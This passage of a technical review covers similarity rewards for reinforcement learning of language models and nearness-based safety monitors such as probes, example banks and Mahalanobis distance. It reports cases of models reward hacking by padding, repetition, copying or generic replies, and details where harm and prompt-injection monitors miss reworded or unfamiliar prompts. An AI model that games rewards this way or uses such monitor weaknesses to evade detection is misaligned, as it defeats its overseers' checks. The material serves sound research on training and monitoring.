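Similarity rewards have worked better where exact matches are too rare for a model to learn from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first adapted an encoder using pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, and checked on a small set of examples that its scores were higher for more equivalent sentences.

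Their reward ignores similarities up to a threshold τ and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1:

R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold corresponds to the model's quality after brief fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. With τ = 0.56, the scores 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 become 0.14, 0.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The reward no longer distinguishes between the two worst answers, whose order may be mostly noise. In the space with the shared offset, all four scores would exceed 0.56 and the threshold would have no effect. If every answer fell below the threshold, the model would learn nothing from the group, which is one reason for the initial fine-tuning.

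Because the encoder places translations close together, an answer that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can still score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward of 1 for answers in a single language, alongside a similarity reward weighted at 1.5. They describe this as a hard constraint, but the formula adds the two rewards. A mixed answer with a perfect similarity would score 1.5, more than the 1.45 for a single-language answer with a rescaled similarity of 0.3. Multiplying the two rewards would make the constraint strict.

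After reinforcement learning, similarity to the reference rose from 0.559 to 0.716 for translation and from 0.577 to 0.640 for headlines. These gains are partly circular, because similarity was also the reward. Word overlap with the references, which was not the reward, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452 for translation and from 0.220 to 0.253 for headlines.

The next table compares these models with ones fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all the data. The overlap measure is BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines. A language model judged which of two outputs was better. The last row is an average score on a Chinese reading test.

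| Measure | Translation: similarity reward | Translation: fine-tuning | Headlines: similarity reward | Headlines: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.452 | 0.601 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Preferred by the judge | 33.5% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Chinese reading | 46.97 | 41.82 | 45.10 | 44.20 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat the similarity reward on translation, even by the measure used as that reward. The similarity reward's advantage there was that the model kept more of its Chinese. On headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, the judge preferred the model trained by similarity. Fine-tuning is therefore probably the better first choice for a builder with plenty of good references and one acceptable wording per question.

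Zhang and colleagues also tried BLEU as the reward in place of embedding similarity, which lowered the final similarity from 0.716 to 0.638. Combining the two lowered it to 0.618, and combining them without the language check lowered it to 0.231. This measure favours the embedding reward, but the last drop shows how much the language check mattered.

### Partial credit in PGSRM

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, used a stronger model to write the references. GPT-4o-mini, the "parent", answered each prompt once, and GPT-2, the "child", earned

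reward = (max(0, cos))^α, with α ≥ 1,

where cos is the cosine between the two answers. The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Plashchinsky tested five tasks: mixing colours, giving antonyms, naming categories, copying text and turning a positive sentence into a negative one.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else stayed near zero on all five tasks because GPT-2 almost never produced a correct answer by chance. The similarity reward rose on all five, reaching about 0.7 to 0.8 for antonyms and 0.35 to 0.5 for categories. This is good evidence that partial credit can get training started where a strict reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

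The results are weaker evidence that GPT-2 learned the tasks, because they are rewards and not accuracies. For antonyms, the vectors came from ConceptNet Numberbatch, which may still place some opposites close together, so a model that repeated "hot" when the reference was "cold" might earn a fairly high reward. For copying, the average reward was around 0.6 to 0.8. An exact copy earns 1, so many of the outputs cannot have been exact.

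On the sentiment task, the reward quickly rose to about 0.4 and stayed there while entropy fell almost to zero. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a value near zero means the model has almost stopped varying its choices. Giving the same fixed reply to every input could produce this result. With α = 1, a baseline of 0.16 among the references would be enough for a fixed reply to earn 0.4. Plashchinsky warns that "generic or templated responses" can score well, and measuring the baseline would show whether that could have happened here.

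### Code repair and other comparisons

In code repair, a model can earn a reward for writing a fix that resembles a programmer's. In one set of experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model initially fixed 41.7% of the bugs in a standard test when it was told which files to change, and 38.8% when it worked from files found by a search. After training with a reward for matching text, it fixed 42.6% and 41.2%, respectively. With a reward for matching meaning, it fixed 43.0% and 42.3%.

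The meaning-based reward helped slightly more, but it came from a large language model, not a representation space. The model read both fixes, and the reward was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether they meant the same thing. Setting rewards below 0.5 to zero improved results by 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points with the text-based reward, and lowered them by 0.1 and 0.2 with the meaning-based one. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that low scores from a better judge can still carry useful information.

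Partial credit doesn't always beat a strict reward. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewarded a model's predicted continuation of a text by the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for that continuation and for the true one. In one comparison on 12 tasks, training with this reward at test time gave an average score of 17.5, compared with 18.0 for an exact-match reward and 16.9 for no test-time training.

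Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, also got their most accurate results without a similarity reward. Their model solved mathematical word problems by writing programs in Prolog. With the simplest set of rewards, for correctness and format, its accuracy reached 89.87%. Two other sets added a reward for similarity to a reference program, measured with Sentence-BERT, and led to lower accuracy. The sets differed in other ways too, so the similarity reward may not be the reason.

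That study also shows a drawback of rewarding only the final result. The most accurate models did most of their reasoning in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Models rewarded for the structure of their programs were less accurate, but they wrote programs that a person could check.

### Rewards from knowledge-graph paths

A knowledge graph can supply a reward without any vectors. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions that a program had built from paths through a medical knowledge graph. Each path is a chain of facts that leads to the correct answer. The reward has two parts:

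- The final answer earns 0.1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- The model's written reasoning earns 1.2 times its coverage of the path, plus 0.3 if it matches at least two of the path's words, up to a total of 1.5. Coverage is the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the reasoning. Repetitive text loses part of this reward.

Suppose the path runs from Parliament House to Canberra to Australia, which gives the four words "parliament", "house", "Canberra" and "Australia". The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" covers two of them and earns a path reward of 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" earns the same, because the path reward depends on which entities the model mentions, not on what it claims about them. Only the reward for the final answer can penalise a false conclusion, and even that may not be enough. A wrong answer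 whose reasoning covers the whole path earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, more than the 0.1 earned by a right answer whose reasoning covers none of it.

Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on 19,660 questions, trained it with GRPO on another 5,000, and tested it on 3,675 new ones.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
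| Right answers earn 1, wrong ones 0 | 79.46% |
| Right answers earn little, wrong ones lose more | 79.54% |
| Path, with right answers earning 1 and wrong ones 0 | 68.03% |
| Path, with the larger penalty for wrong answers | 82.20% |
| Path, right answers, word overlap and style of reasoning | 55.21% |

The path reward alone worked about as well as a reward for correct answers, and the best combination of the two gained a further 2.7 points. But another combination did worse than fine-tuning alone. With 3,675 test questions, the margin of error from sampling the questions is less than two points either way, so the large drops are real differences between the trained models. They could still reflect unstable training, because each group had only two answers. This made the advantages always 1 and −1, so even a trivial difference in path coverage produced a full-strength update.

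Kansal and Jha also tested a reward for the share of words that the model's reasoning had in common with an expert explanation. They applied it without the initial fine-tuning and always alongside the reward for right answers. Adding it lowered accuracy at all three training set sizes, most clearly with the full 24,660 questions, where accuracy fell from 70.18% to 65.77%.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, the best reward raised accuracy to 83.62%, from 75.95% with fine-tuning alone. The gain was 7.5 points on questions that needed four linked facts and 11.1 points on those that needed five, although the training questions had needed at most three. These results are good evidence for using path rewards where a graph covers the subject. They don't show that a path reward is better than an embedding reward, which the study did not test.

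### How models exploit similarity rewards

Models often find ways to raise a reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In the documented cases with similarity rewards, the simplest way is to write more. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording or text, and rewarded it for matching a reference list. The measure ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and could only improve the chance of a match, and the model began to write long lists. The study then penalized answers longer than the reference. In one version, an answer with four times as many words as the reference gets a penalty factor of 0.25.

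*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that exploited a similarity reward in two ways. At first, the model earned the reward by writing critiques that covered the points people had made. It wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to F1, which also penalises irrelevant points, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. The similarity reward kept rising while the reward for correct results fell, which is a useful warning sign. The researchers had to instruct the judge that measured similarity to check for repetition first.

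Copying is a risk when the references are visible or memorable. *RLNVR* (2025) scores a new social media post by comparing it with earlier ones. It multiplies each earlier post's similarity to the new post by the earlier post's success, rated from 0 to 1, and takes the highest result. An exact copy of the most successful post would earn 1, the maximum. Any reward of this form needs a separate penalty for copying.

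In most of these failures, the model exploits a property the score leaves out, such as length, repetition or language. A separate rule for that property is often easier to build than a better representation space. But each rule adds another reward to the mixture, with its own scale, and Kansal and Jha's results show that some mixtures can do very badly.

### Checks before training

1. Score the labelled test answers in groups, one group per question, as the training will, and count how often a wrong answer outscores a correct one. A general correlation is not enough. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the similarity scores of three encoders, and concluded that its reward was robust to the choice. But a correlation of 0.75 means that the scores share only 56% of their variance, and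 the figure doesn't show whether the encoders rank answers to the same question in the same order.
2. Test what a fixed reply can earn. Calculate √b from the references, then score a few hundred stock replies against all of them and record the highest average. If it is close to the average reward of the untrained model, centre the vectors or try another encoder.
3. Measure the noise. Take one answer, vary only its punctuation, capital letters and spacing, and find the standard deviation of the scores. If a typical group of real answers has a similar spread, the model will mostly learn formatting. One solution is to skip groups whose spread is below the noise, and another is to divide by a fixed number instead of σ.
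4. Compare measures on a short training run, since the best one for grading may not be the best reward. *SAEPO* (2026) uses similarity to decide which tokens in an answer deserve credit, and tried cosine, Jaccard similarity, distance and the inner product. Cosine gave the highest average accuracy, but the study tested this on a single small model.

### Checks during training

1. Grade a fixed set of questions regularly with a judge that plays no part in the reward, and have people read some of the answers. If the reward rises while the independent grades fall, stop and go back to an earlier version of the model. The verbose model in the study by Li and colleagues shows that one language-model judge may miss the problem.
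2. Track the spread of rewards within groups, the entropy and the length of the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model in training to repair software whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, while its answers shrank to about four tokens. The program kept running normally. Its reward was pass or fail, and almost every group consisted entirely of failures, so there was no spread to learn from. Partial credit makes such groups rarer, but the spread also vanishes if all the answers become identical.
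3. Measure how similar the answers to different questions are, and compare the result with the baseline for the references. If the model's answers are more alike than the references and becoming more so, they are probably turning generic. Scores for single answers cannot reveal this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when a model settles on a few outputs, each of them may still score highly.
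4. Read a random sample of complete outputs at every stage. In *ECHO* (2026), a model that learned from ranked lists of responses put the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, yet almost everything it wrote itself had degenerated into one repeated, meaningless token. Fourteen of the 17 models in the study collapsed in this way. The training used rankings, not similarity, but the same check would catch a similar failure under any reward.

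## Using nearness as a monitor

A monitor uses nearness to raise alarms rather than to grade answers. It checks the messages a model receives, or the model's internal state as it processes them, for signs of harm. These messages have no reference answers, so the monitor compares them with examples its developers collected beforehand. Two rates describe how well it works. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that do.

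### Four designs

An example bank stores the vectors of known bad messages, b₁ to bₙ, and scores a new message x by its closest match:

score(x) = the largest of cos(x, b₁), …, cos(x, bₙ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To cover a new kind of attack, a developer only has to add a vector to the bank.

To summarise the examples as a concept direction, the developer runs harmful and harmless messages through a language model, averages the internal states for each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The score is the dot product of a new state with this direction. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested a cosine version called Latent Guard in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Latent Guard subtracts a state's cosine similarity to the harmless average from its cosine similarity to the harmful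 one, then averages the result over all the model's layers.

A monitor can also measure distance from normal data, which requires no harmful examples. The developer collects vectors from ordinary messages and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

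A large distance means the message is unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version that measures a message's distance to a safe mean and an unsafe mean, and flags the message as unfamiliar if it is far from both.

A linear probe learns a weight vector w and a bias b from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, and raises an alarm when w·x + b is above 0. The same type of classifier works on internal states, sentence-encoder vectors and word counts, so researchers can compare the three fairly.

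### How geometry affects each design

Example banks that use cosine similarity have the same problems it does. A shared offset raises every score, so a threshold taken from another space may flag every message. A larger bank can also flag more harmless messages. If each of 1,000 examples independently matched 0.001% of harmless messages, the bank would flag about 1% of them. A single hub could flag even more, since the central text in the earlier example passed the threshold with about 16% of unrelated texts. Nielsen and colleagues found nuisance hubs like this in the hidden states of language models.

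For concept directions, subtracting one cosine from another cancels most of a shared offset, but dimensions with very large values can still dominate the result. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the harmfulness directions of a model and its successor. Without rescaling, the cosine between them ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 as the prompts changed. Tsatsos attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values and relies on rescaled vectors instead.

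Mahalanobis distance corrects for uneven variance. Suppose normal messages have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A message 10 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 1, while a message 1 unit away along the second has a distance of 10. This is the same as whitening the space and measuring ordinary distance, so it also magnifies noise in directions that barely vary. It needs a lot of data because it uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which for 4,096 dimensions exists only if the matrix comes from more than 4,096 examples. One workaround, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried, is to use only the directions with the most variance.

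Averaging the token vectors before measuring distance can also hide an anomaly, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. A text with two tokens at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same average as a text with two tokens at (0, 0), so the monitor cannot distinguish them.

A linear probe avoids many of these problems. Suppose every vector x becomes z = Ax + c, where A is any invertible matrix. This covers shifting, rotating and stretching the space. The new weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and bias b′ = b − w′·c give

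w′·z + b′ = w·x + w′·c + b − w′·c = w·x + b

When the developer refits or converts the probe for the new space, every message keeps its score, so every decision stays the same. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that linear probes with a bias are the simplest useful family of scores with this property. If the developer applies the old probe to the changed vectors, the scores and decisions may change.

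Most developers train probes with a penalty on large weights, which breaks the invariance. For example, a probe with weights (1, 3) gives the message (1, 1) a score of 4. Stretching the second axis threefold turns the message into (1, 3), and the weights (1, 1) then give it the same score. But the sum of the squared weights, a common penalty, falls from 10 to 2, so training favours different boundaries in the two spaces. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting the penalty along with the weights would restore the invariance, but refitting with a standard penalty in each space does not.

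The penalty matters more when data is scarce. When vectors have more dimensions than there are examples, many boundaries usually separate the examples perfectly, and the penalty helps determine which one training selects. Tsatsos, for example, trained probes on 450 prompts in spaces with 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. Mishra and colleagues found that probes trained on only 200 examples pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the difference between the two class averages, with a median cosine of 0.999, so a probe trained on that few examples is practically a concept direction.

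Extra harmless examples can help when harmful ones are rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain disappeared.

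### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 112 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, and confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless test messages.

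Calibrated scores depend on the mix of messages too. If half the calibration examples were harmful, a message to this service that scored 0.9 would have less than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

Developers often use a fast monitor to select messages for a slower check. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) calculated how much checking this requires for AI agents that read emails, files and web pages, where attackers can hide instructions called prompt injections. When 1% of items contained injections, a standard probe at its default threshold sent 315,000 of every million items to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

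In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe for cyberattack requests with a language model that judged only the uncertain cases. The combination used the language model for 8% of messages and had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Probes and text classifiers on the same prompts

Mishra and colleagues compared monitors on 15 language models, training most of the monitors on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. On held-out prompts from familiar sources, all the monitors were nearly perfect, with AUCs of at least 0.96.

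The harder test used 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones included requests in slang, requests with a persuasive justification, and jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards. The 536 harmless ones contained alarming words or the same jailbreak wrapping. For each language model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The models refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts.

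| Monitor | Input | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | internal states | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, rescaled, later layers only | internal states | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Linear probe | internal states | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | internal states | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Linear classifier | word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier | sentence-encoder vectors | 0.79 | 32.7% |
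| Small neural network | sentence-encoder vectors | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard ranked prompts worse than word counts did. Rescaling helped, as the geometry suggests, but that version also left out the early layers, which may explain part of the gain. The linear probe did about as well as the same classifier on sentence-encoder vectors, which suggests that internal states gave little extra information about harm. They did help with persuasive justifications, where the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher. Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained as a safety classifier, caught the most, but its training data was different.

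These monitors used the internal state at the end of the user's request. When the researchers moved the original Latent Guard to the last position before the model's reply, it caught 44% of the harmful prompts. But its score mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. Such a monitor therefore has little to detect when the model is fully set to comply with a harmful prompt, which is when it is needed most.

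### Near-misses for a monitor

For a monitor, a near-miss is a harmless message that resembles a harmful one. *SafeSwitch* (2025) lists questions that its probes wrongly flagged, including how to kill a mosquito and how Black people suffered discrimination under Jim Crow. Text classifiers make similar errors. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one safety model, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three.

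Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but only one asks for harmful help. For example, one might be about deploying malware and the other about analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained monitors on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, set their thresholds to catch about 95% of the harmful ones, and applied the monitors unchanged to the pairs.

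| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, five models | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Trained probes, five models | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Word counts | 73% | 66% |
| Short character sequences | 79% | 80% |
| Covariance-corrected scores, three models | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The concept directions responded to the topic more than to the request. They flagged at most 1.2% of a standard set of harmless prompts with alarming words, so that test did not reveal the problem. The trained probes, both linear and nonlinear, instead missed many harmful requests.

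The covariance-corrected scores adjust for uneven variance, much as Mahalanobis distance does. Their better results may not come from this adjustment alone, because Schwarz fitted them to a larger and more varied set of examples. On three other sets of pairs, the scores caught between 56% and 91% of the harmful requests.

Training on near-misses helped more reliably. Probes trained on some of the pairs reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest, compared with 0.701 to 0.860 for the original concept directions. A classifier trained the same way on word counts reached 0.955, so the wording of the pairs also helped distinguish them.

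Kale and Vishwanath found a similar benefit for prompt injections. In the usual test, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, so they added harmless near-misses to the training data. The table shows the median share of items that probes flagged across six models, in applications that appeared in training.

| Item the agent has just read | Right verdict | Standard probe | Probe trained with near-misses |
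|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in the conversation, no injection | no alarm | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | no alarm | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | no alarm | 90% | 33% |
| Attacker's request in plain text | alarm | 98% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data, although the new probe also used a different training procedure. With the new procedure but the old data, the first three figures were 59%, 95% and 81%. At the default threshold, the new probe sent 74,000 items per million to the second check instead of 315,000. Near-misses also helped a word-count classifier, cutting its false alarm rate on harmless notices in the attack's format from 81% to 4%.

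### Topics and styles absent from training

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on two Gemma 3 models were about 99% to 100% accurate on data like their training examples, but only 7.5% to 34.2% accurate on two unseen collections of harmful prompts.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a probe on each dataset after training it on the others. At a strict threshold, the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and Llama Guard flagged 3.0%. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests and the probe only 64.7%, but on jailbreaks the probe's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's. Two smaller text classifiers did worse. One caught none of the openly harmful requests, and the other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

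Mahalanobis distance is meant to catch unfamiliar failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on data that excluded seven types of bad behaviour, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and insecure code. With thresholds set to give 1% false alarms on familiar conversations, the classifier caught an average of 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. Detection rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

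A large distance means that a message is unusual, but unusual messages can be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the normal data, it flagged 7.6%, with no loss of detection. So few examples were probably enough because they added variance in the directions that set Swahili apart, and the formula gives less weight to directions in which normal data vary more.

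Length is another common problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Their probes instead use the highest-scoring token or window of tokens. But a single odd token can then trigger an alarm, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens.

These results do not show how well the monitors would withstand attackers who adapt to them, and performance would probably be worse.

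### Checks for a monitor

1. Count the alarms for each bank example. Run several thousand ordinary messages through the monitor and record which stored example caused each alarm. If a bank of 200 examples raises 1,000 alarms, the average is five each, so an example with 300 is probably a hub. Read some of its matches, then remove it or give it a stricter threshold, and count again in case another example takes its place.
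2. Measure errors separately for each near-miss relation. Useful harmless cases include the same topic with a legitimate purpose, an alarming word in an innocent sense, ordinary text in an attack's format, and an unfamiliar language. Include harmful requests in slang and with persuasive justifications too. Run a word-count classifier on the same cases to see whether the vectors add anything.
3. Set the threshold on the traffic that the monitor will examine. With thresholds from their training applications, Kale and Vishwanath's word-count classifier stopped 38% of successful attacks in new applications. With thresholds from the new applications' own traffic, it stopped 87%. Their probe did better with the old threshold, at 82%, than with the new one, at 74%, so test both options.
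4. Measure everything again after a model update. In Tsatsos's tests on four model families, updates rotated the harmfulness direction by 17° to 35°, but the AUC of an unchanged probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like its training data. The angle did not predict the change, so it cannot replace a new test. A stable AUC is not enough either. The original models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another source, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on successors trained to imitate a reasoning model. Example banks, class averages and covariance matrices also need recalculating, because they describe the old model's space.
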